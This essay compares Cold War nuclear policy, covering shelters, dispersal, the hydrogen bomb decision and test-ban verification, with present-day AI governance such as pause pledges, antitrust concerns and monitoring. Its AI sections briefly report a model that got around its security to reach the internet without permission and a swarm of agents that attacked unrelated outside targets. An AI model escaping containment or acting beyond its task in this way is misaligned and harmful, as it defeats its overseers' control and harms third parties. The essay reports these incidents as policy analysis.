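The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, supported the shelters. He argued that they would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy who knew Americans could survive an attack would expect them to retaliate. He compared their $22.5 billion cost with the $40 billion the country spent on its armed forces every year. Budget officials expected the shelters to leave the government with a deficit of $19 billion over five years. Dulles preferred to rely on retaliation, and feared that allies who could not afford shelters would feel abandoned. In 1958 Eisenhower settled for research, a few prototypes and advice to householders, who would have to pay for their own shelters.

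Kennedy reopened the question during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. He asked for money to find shelter space in existing buildings, mark it and stock it with food and water, and Congress voted the full amount within weeks. By 1963 surveyors had found room for more than 100 million people, though much of it was in city centres, where the blast would kill people before fallout did. Kennedy's next budget included subsidies for new shelters in schools and hospitals, which would have cost far more, and Congress would not pay for them.

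A Swiss law of 1963 required owners of new buildings to include shelters or pay towards public ones, and the country eventually had more shelter places than inhabitants. The cost became a small part of the price of each building, so the programme did not need legislators to approve large new funding every year. Switzerland was also neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so nobody could mistake its shelters for preparation to start a war. The most likely danger it faced was fallout from a war between other countries, and concrete cellars protect well against fallout.

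### Why the United States did so little

In a 1946 essay that Air Force Magazine reprinted, the American strategist Bernard Brodie doubted that engineers could build adequate shelters against a direct attack, and thought evacuating cities in a crisis would be almost as hard. According to the History News Network, other Americans thought the time would be better spent easing the tensions that might lead to war.

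Regional rivalry also made dispersal harder. When officials met industrial developers in September 1951, representatives from Alabama and Louisiana wanted to know how the policy would bring them factories from the Northeast. The officials assured everyone that no region would gain at another's expense, which made the policy acceptable but gave the South little reason to support it. City plans also risked legal challenges. A 1954 report for Milwaukee recommended banning new buildings in the city centre unless they replaced old ones, and its author expected to have to defend some of his proposals in the Supreme Court.

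The hydrogen bomb then made the planners' distances obsolete. The distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. The Hiroshima bomb had destroyed most buildings within about a mile. The bomb that the United States tested in March 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful, so it would do the same within about ten miles, which was Truman's entire safety margin. If it hit the middle of the nine-mile ribbon city, it would destroy the whole city. Ben Moreell, a retired admiral who ran a steel company, warned that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three-quarters of American steelmaking capacity. Dispersing just a quarter of the industry, as he and other steel executives recommended, would have cost about $10 billion.

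For a time, officials planned to evacuate cities, since Soviet bombers would take hours to arrive. Missiles that could arrive in about half an hour made this impractical. Fallout shelters still made sense for people far from a target, but Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, came to think that the Soviet Union could cancel out any large American programme to limit damage by buying more missiles, and that the missiles would cost less than the programme.

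Shelters might deter an attack, as Hoegh argued, by showing that the United States was ready to retaliate, but they might equally show that it was ready to attack first and survive the response. Americans later saw Soviet shelters this way. Blanchard, a federal civil defence planner, describes the fear that Moscow's large programme was part of an effort to become able to fight, and perhaps win, a nuclear war. It is hard to say how much the worry that shelters would look aggressive influenced Congress, which had already cut civil defence budgets by 90% when the American programme was too small to alarm anyone.

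### Whether the bomb created the suburbs

American suburbs grew enormously in the 1950s, and some scholars partly attribute this to defence policy. A University of Manitoba thesis, *Defensive dispersal and the nuclear imperative in postwar planning*, points out that the bomb gave planners a strong argument for low-density building, highways and clearing old districts. *Disaster and decentralization* finds that disaster scenarios affected cities in "subtle yet pervasive ways". Galison stresses the tax relief and the interstate highways, which Congress funded in 1956 with about $25 billion. In 1954, Eisenhower had told the state governors that the existing roads would be appallingly inadequate in an atomic war.

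There is little evidence that defence had a large effect on suburban growth. Roosevelt had promoted a national road network in the 1930s, partly to create jobs, and federal engineers had published plans for one by 1943. Galison concedes that housing shortages, land prices and racial tension were already driving people out of the cities. Truman's own figures are a better test, and they show no marked move of industry away from the old centres by 1951, after six years of warnings about the bomb. Neither Galison nor the two other studies compare plants that needed a certificate with similar plants that did not, which a convincing case would require. Defence probably made suburban growth easier to justify and somewhat cheaper, without being its main cause.

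### Resistance to the misuse of AI

The closest counterpart in AI governance is the effort to make society harder to harm with AI, whoever has it. Much of this work concerns software, because criminals already use AI to break into computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described their methods in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026). Its officials had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers ran security-testing tools on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models. The agents searched faster and more thoroughly than people, but they exploited only familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. The officials thought good security practice would prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

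That statement describes the attacks of one autumn. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the UK AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. The institute's "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) reports that nobody had planted a weakness in the network and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. But good practice may no longer stop nearly every attack once criminals have models this capable.

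Cyber defenders have a great advantage over the planners of the 1950s, because a software fix protects everyone who installs it at almost no extra cost, while each family needed its own shelter. AI also helps to find the flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the makers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

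The hard part is getting the fixes installed. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it becomes an easier target. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that an attacker will get in, and to prepare to detect the breach and recover. Help may be scarce when they need it, since some security firms reportedly cannot keep up with demand, though others disagree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

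Defenders also cannot hand their work to AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacking program can immediately detect whether it has got in, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending program often has no clear sign of success, and a mistaken change can shut down the business it protects, so a person has to approve each step.

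Defence can keep pace when it costs less than the attack needed to overcome it, and when it is in place before the attacker improves. Dispersal met neither condition. It would have taken ten years, and the bomb became a thousand times more powerful in less than nine. Software defence does better on cost. Whether it can be in place in time depends largely on how long criminals have to wait for models as good as the best ones. The leading open models are some months behind, so software makers with early access to stronger models have about that long to find and fix flaws. This helps a company that updates its systems every night much more than a hospital or waterworks with old equipment that is hard to update.

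Other kinds of misuse look more like the shelter problem. If AI helped someone make a dangerous virus, governments would need masks, vaccines and clean air in buildings, and somebody would have to make, pay for and deliver each of them. Defensive preparations like these would at least not threaten other countries, except for tighter security at AI data centres, which would weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

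The Swiss way of paying for shelters may also suit software security. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to build security into networked products and supply fixes for them, which adds the cost to the price, as the Swiss law did with cellars. Most of these duties are due to begin in December 2027, and products already on the market will be largely exempt.

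## The decision whether to build the hydrogen bomb

The US government built the hydrogen bomb, which made the dispersal planners' distances obsolete, against the advice of its own scientific advisers. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to make the bomb, then called the "Super". Eight members met in October 1949, while the ninth was abroad, and unanimously advised against it. Truman overruled them three months later.

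### Why the power of a hydrogen bomb has no ceiling

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb also joins light ones, usually those of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen.

The explosive power of a fission bomb has a practical limit. A chain reaction starts by itself once enough fissile material is in one place, so designers have to keep the material apart or uncompressed until firing, which gets harder as the amount grows. The most powerful pure fission bomb the United States tested had the force of 500,000 tons of high explosive.

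Deuterium, by contrast, does not fuse until it is heated to tens of millions of degrees, which in practice requires exploding a fission bomb beside it. A designer can therefore keep adding more without setting it off. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained to Lilienthal, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, that deuterium was cheap and that the energy released would rise in proportion to the amount used. The committee said that only the need to deliver the bomb would limit its power, and that a bomb delivered by ship would have no limit.

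The committee expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area, because the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy.

### The committee's two recommendations

The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report it asked for more fissile material, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosters", fission bombs that use a little fusion fuel to increase their power.

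Some of the committee's objections to the Super were technical. The bomb would probably need tritium. Making an atom of tritium in a reactor uses a neutron that could instead make an atom of plutonium, which is about eighty times as heavy, so each gram of tritium would mean about 80 grams less plutonium. The only way to show that a design worked would be to build and explode it. Still, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

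The members agreed that the United States should promise not to develop the Super but disagreed about whether the promise should depend on the Soviet Union. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment. They wrote that a Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They thought that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from making their own, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. They also hoped the American example would help limit war. When the government questioned Oppenheimer's loyalty in 1954, he first suggested that their opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he then conceded that the six had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

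The Nobel Prize-winning physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but proposed a more conditional policy. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop it. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* credits Oppenheimer with the idea of negotiating a ban, but the statement Oppenheimer signed does not mention negotiations.

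Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test a Super before it could rely on one, and other countries could detect so large a test from far away. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific had collected radioactive dust from the Soviet atomic test, even though that test was far smaller than a test of the Super would be. If the Soviets broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

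The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, not to develop the hydrogen bomb, avoided both of the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. No inspectors would have to enter the Soviet Union, and neither side would have to go first, because neither had a hydrogen bomb to give up. But the pledge offered no way to detect research. The Soviet Union could have prepared a test in secret and then stayed ahead until the Americans caught up. Fermi and Rabi also did not say what the United States should do if Moscow refused to sign.

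### The case for building it

Edward Teller had been working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He also thought international control would be more stable if the negotiators knew the full extent of what they had to control. Oppenheimer's committee had no good answer to the argument that scientists could only delay the bomb, except that a delay might be worth having.

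Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote to Truman in November 1949 that the United States should not give up any weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. He doubted that moral arguments would restrain a government of atheists. Senator McMahon, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told Truman that he saw no moral line between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. This was a strong reply to the moral objection, because American planners already intended to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. That autumn McMahon also had his staff study how the hydrogen bomb would affect international control (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy 1950).

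The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to know whether the bomb would work, but did not ask for a crash programme. In January 1950 they called voluntarily renouncing it "foolhardy altruism". They feared that if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, it could intimidate America's allies and demoralise Americans. The committee's point about retaliation addressed the fear of an attack better than it addressed these fears. Governments in Western Europe might not have believed that 170 atomic bombs were as good as a hydrogen bomb that only Moscow had.

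### Truman's decision

Lilienthal and two other commissioners opposed the bomb, while Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, they told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves and that one bomb would obliterate at least 100 square miles. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Acheson, now Secretary of State, and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. The debate was meant to be secret, but Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the project on television on 1 November, and newspapers soon reported on it.

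Acheson told an aide that he did not see how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 he and the other two advisers met Truman for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. Truman announced that day that he had directed the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Within days Britain arrested Fuchs, who had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946.

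Truman's question and Acheson's objection were good reasons to reject the promise that Oppenheimer and Conant wanted, but not to reject the proposal from Fermi and Rabi. If the Soviets could build the bomb, that was a reason to find out whether they would agree not to. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed the "neglected alternative", which both the bomb's opponents and its supporters disregarded. McGeorge Bundy, who was Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in the same magazine that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

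### The proposal to postpone the first test

The design Teller favoured in 1949 did not work. Early in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses fusion fuel in a separate stage. The commission scheduled the first full test for 1 November 1952.

In April 1952 Acheson appointed a panel on disarmament, with Oppenheimer again as chairman and Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among its members. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that Nitze, who had led the review behind NSC 68, attended a meeting in May. Bush suggested offering the Soviets a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* explains that Moscow refused any inspections, but that a ban on such large explosions would not need them.

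The panel asked the government to postpone the test while it considered the offer. The test was due three days before a presidential election and would commit the winner. It would also make a ban harder to negotiate, and its fallout might help Soviet designers. The National Security Council's committee on atomic energy rejected a postponement in October. Robert Lovett, by then Secretary of Defense, wanted any papers on the subject destroyed. Truman would have welcomed a technical excuse to wait until after the vote, and a commissioner flew to the Pacific to look for one, but the weather suited the original date.

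The offer was in one respect harder to make in 1952 than in 1949, because the United States now had a lead to give up. But the United States would have kept its design, and the Soviets did not yet have an equivalent.

| Date | Country | Force in tons of high explosive | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 million | The two-stage design worked, in an 80-ton apparatus that no aircraft could carry |
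| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400,000 | A single-stage bomb, small enough to carry, that got most of its energy from fission and could not be made much larger |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 million | A two-stage bomb could be small enough to deliver |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 million | The Soviets had a two-stage bomb of their own |

The committee was right about how powerful hydrogen bombs could be. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested one with the force of 50 million tons of TNT. But the committee was wrong to think that small hydrogen bombs could never compete with fission bombs. Most warheads today use fusion, and many are less powerful than the largest fission bomb.

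### Whether waiting would have been safe

The physicist Herbert York became the first head of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 and later turned against the arms race. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He argued that a Soviet test would have given the United States enough warning to start its own programme, and that American fission bombs, including one with a yield equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT, would have protected the country in the meantime.

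The dates broadly support York's case for waiting. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to its first full test. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet two-stage bomb. At the end of 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 200, so a Soviet lead of six months would have been alarming but probably not dangerous. But York's case assumes that American designers would have found the two-stage idea as quickly as they actually did, and that a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb could have survived politically after a Soviet test.

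Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from pursuing it. He thought they would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or as stupidity. Soviet theoretical work had begun by 1948, which supports his view, but the government did not order the first hydrogen bomb to be built until 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

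Sakharov's argument is a strong one against leading by example, but a weaker one against a test ban, which did not depend on Stalin's goodwill or on his stopping research. Stalin could have kept designing bombs, but he could not have known whether they worked without a test that the Americans would detect. The historian Barton Bernstein asked in "Crossing the Rubicon" (1989) whether the 1952 proposal was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb, and Bundy believed that it may have been a great one.

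Stalin would probably have refused a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, but offering one would have done the United States little harm. He died on 5 March 1953, four months after the American test and five months before the Soviet one. If the United States had postponed its test until that spring, his successors would have considered the offer before either country had tested. They had a bomb nearly ready and might well have refused too. Diplomats began to discuss a test ban in 1954, after both countries had tested.

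### Promises of restraint in AI

Like the members of Oppenheimer's committee, people who want restraint in AI disagree about whether it should depend on what rivals do. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. According to the institute, almost 65,000 people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

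Neither of the statement's conditions for lifting the ban concerns other countries. The same was true of the promise that Oppenheimer and Conant wanted, but they opposed the Super in itself, whereas the statement would allow superintelligence once it was safe and people wanted it. The statement does not address what the United States should do if China went ahead, while Fermi and Rabi at least raised the equivalent question about the Super.

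The companies have so far slowed down only briefly and one at a time. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around its security and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

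Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Amodei is measuring the company's sacrifice and Lifland the benefit to the world. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the six weeks, so much of the progress will still happen in other ways. Investors do not seem to have considered the sacrifice large either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

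The waiting period should have more effect if developers keep observing it. Lifland estimates that 14 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day one. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But they would have to be badly wrong for such waiting periods to add the "year or two" that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says could greatly reduce the risk.

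Lifland's own recommendation is much closer to Fermi and Rabi's. The United States would pause AI research at once and offer China an agreement. It would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely could. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai likewise argues that a laboratory that stops alone merely falls behind, so a pause should bind leading laboratories in several countries and be verified.

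### The antitrust suit

American law may make it harder for companies to make a conditional promise than an unconditional one. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that this was an unlawful agreement among competitors that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

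The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and may ask the government for regulation, but they object to companies slowing down together. On this reading of the law, Anthropic may delay its own training but may not promise to do so on condition that OpenAI does the same, even though each company would give up less and achieve more under such a promise. The plaintiffs may lose, because three executives did not obviously make a contract with a rival by publicly agreeing with his essay. The threat of a suit could still discourage the companies from working out the details needed to turn general approval into a real limit.

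Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. His worry is reasonable, since the leading companies would benefit from a limit that also held back smaller rivals. A limit set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, and Congress would decide how strict it should be. Meanwhile, Trump and six companies have signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

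### Violations without an explosion

Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb did not require inspectors, because any country building one would have to test it, and other countries could detect the test. AI developers also have to test their models, but they can do so in the data centre where they trained them, and these tests release nothing like radioactive debris for a rival to collect.

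Outsiders can spot the data centre that a very large training run needs. But at the start of 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) already described growing evidence that developers were getting improvements in other ways, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A country that watched only for very large training runs could miss these improvements. A breach of the 14-day rule would be even harder to detect. If a researcher asked the new model for help on the third day, the only trace might be in the company's own records.

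Accidents sometimes reveal what a laboratory has built. Amodei cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But such an accident reveals a dangerous capability only after it exists, and a careful violator would have fewer accidents.

The remaining way to check is through people inside the laboratory. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, like the supervisors regulators place in some banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Employees might also report a violation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of several frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, because the world does not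 yet have them. Evaluators and employees could probably expose an American company that broke its word. They would be much less help against a secret government project, whose managers would choose staff for their loyalty and admit no evaluators. To rule out such a project, each country would have to let foreigners into its laboratories, as Baruch had asked of the Soviet Union.

Late detection would also do more harm with AI. In 1949 the United States could risk learning of a Soviet hydrogen bomb only at its first test, because it already had atomic bombs with which to retaliate. Nuclear weapons might still deter a country with a secret lead in AI from an open attack, but they would not stop it from using that lead to build the next model.

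## From general disarmament to the test ban of 1963

From 1954, diplomats discussed a ban on nuclear tests alongside the abolition of nearly all weapons. The plans for abolition kept failing because governments disagreed over what inspectors would be allowed to see. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and that needed no inspectors.

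### Plans to abolish most weapons

In May 1955 the Soviet Union surprised Western governments by accepting limits on armed forces that those governments had proposed. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would each keep between 1 and 1.5 million troops, and Britain and France 650,000 each. A ban on nuclear weapons would begin once states had made three-quarters of the cuts, and international observers would watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack. But the Soviet Union also conceded in its proposal that a government could make bombs without inspectors finding them. American officials thought this was a fatal gap, and in September the United States suspended all its earlier disarmament positions, including the troop limits that the Soviet Union had accepted.

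Eisenhower made his own offer at a summit in Geneva that July. Under his "Open Skies" plan, the two countries would exchange maps of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev called it spying. The Soviet Union would have revealed more than the United States, since it kept most of its bases secret, while anyone could learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers and published maps. The United States then photographed Soviet territory without permission, from U-2 aircraft starting in 1956 and from satellites starting in August 1960.

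The most ambitious plan came in September 1961, when John McCloy, who had served on Acheson's committee in 1946, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for "general and complete disarmament". States would give up all nuclear weapons and keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a United Nations peace force. They would disarm in stages, under strict international control, and no stage would give either side an advantage. The two men could not agree on whether inspectors could count the weapons a state still had. McCloy wanted them to, because inspectors who only watch a country destroy 100 missiles do not know whether it has 50 left or 500. Zorin would let them see only the destruction, because he regarded anything more as espionage. Both governments presented draft disarmament treaties in 1962, but neither was adopted.

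These plans also held up the test ban. According to TIME's *A Test-Ban Primer*, from 1955 to 1957 Eisenhower would negotiate a ban only as part of a package that included a halt to making fissile material for weapons.

### Fallout from the Bravo test

The public wanted a test ban because of fallout. On 1 March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died and several became seriously ill. In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Later that year, debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan.

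*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the scientific quarrel that followed. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric tests continued. Teller answered that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both could be right, since a very small risk to each person still means many deaths across the world's population. The Atomic Energy Commission's February 1955 report on fallout persuaded few critics, who saw it as an excuse for testing.

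In 1957 the Soviet Union offered to accept monitoring posts on its territory and a two- or three-year pause in testing. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, it announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect violations. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

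### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They quickly agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air from sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and explosions in the ocean from sound travelling through the water. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because a deep enough explosion releases no debris and distant observers have only the shaking of the ground, which might also come from an earthquake. The experts had data from a single underground nuclear test, the American Rainier shot of September 1957, which had the force of 1,700 tons of high explosive (1.7 kilotons).

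They relied on the first movement of the ground. Earthquakes and explosions both send out a pressure wave, called the P-wave, which arrives before any other. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. One clear downward movement therefore rules out an explosion. Upward movements at every station are inconclusive unless the stations surround the source. The first movement must also stand out from the constant slight trembling of the ground, so the method works poorly for weak events.

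The number of stations depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations and wanted to use existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. Western experts objected that a government could reverse its own seismographs' readings by switching a few wires, which would make a bomb look like an earthquake. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which would identify the same share of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The conference recommended a network based on his plan.

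The experts estimated that the network would still leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year unidentified. Inspectors would have to visit the site of an unidentified event to look for evidence of a test. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the search area at 40 to 80 square miles for each inspection. The Western governments wanted an inspection after every unidentified event. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

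### The Hardtack data and the big hole

Formal treaty talks opened on 31 October 1958. In January 1959 the American delegation presented results from Hardtack II, underground tests held in Nevada just before the talks. The signals were weaker than expected, so an explosion of a given size resembled a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. Background noise also made the first movement harder to read. The Americans now thought that Penney's network could identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

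The Soviet delegates first refused to consider the new data because the Americans had not used the model of seismograph that the experts had specified. They later made the better objection that the Americans had averaged in readings from stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away. A layer deep in the earth weakens seismic waves at that distance, so including those readings made the explosions look smaller than they were.

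Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then found a way to hide underground tests. A bomb set off in solid rock crushes the surrounding rock and shakes the ground strongly. If it goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure is lower by the time it reaches the walls, and the rock springs back without breaking. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one kiloton. An American panel thought a factor of ten more realistic, which would still hide a 50-kiloton bomb among five-kiloton events. Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it.

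Chemical explosions in cavities supported the theory in 1960, though with a factor smaller than 300. But digging a cavity was hard. The United States planned one for a nuclear explosion of only 100 tons, and expected the construction to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than $3.2 million and had not begun construction, even though it did not need to hide the work.

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that registered above seismic magnitude 4.75. The American formula was m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, so 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that all three countries also stop smaller tests for the time being. Neither side knew that the relation between magnitude and yield depended on the rock. At the main Soviet test site, magnitude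 4.75 later proved to correspond to only about 2.5 kilotons, so the threshold would have restricted Soviet tests much more than American ones.

### The moratorium and its collapse

The three governments stopped testing while the talks went on. The moratorium was never a treaty, and it had no inspectors. It lasted from November 1958 until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest series of tests yet, blaming the Berlin crisis and French testing, which had begun in February 1960. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks later, but the country was poorly prepared. Its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like a plan to resume testing.

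There is no good evidence that the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union held a full test in secret during the moratorium. The Soviet Union did secretly prepare for the tests it later held openly. A panel led by Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for these tests during the pause. Monitoring posts would not have prevented this, because they could detect only explosions.

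### A few inspections apart

Research begun in 1959 slowly improved the prospects for detecting tests. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated earlier. By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified, so they could ask for fewer inspections. The table draws on Richards and Zavales, TIME's *World test ban chronology* and, for April 1963, a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

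| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted on Soviet territory | Inspections a year Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

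The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more willing to compromise. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already said two to four a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten.

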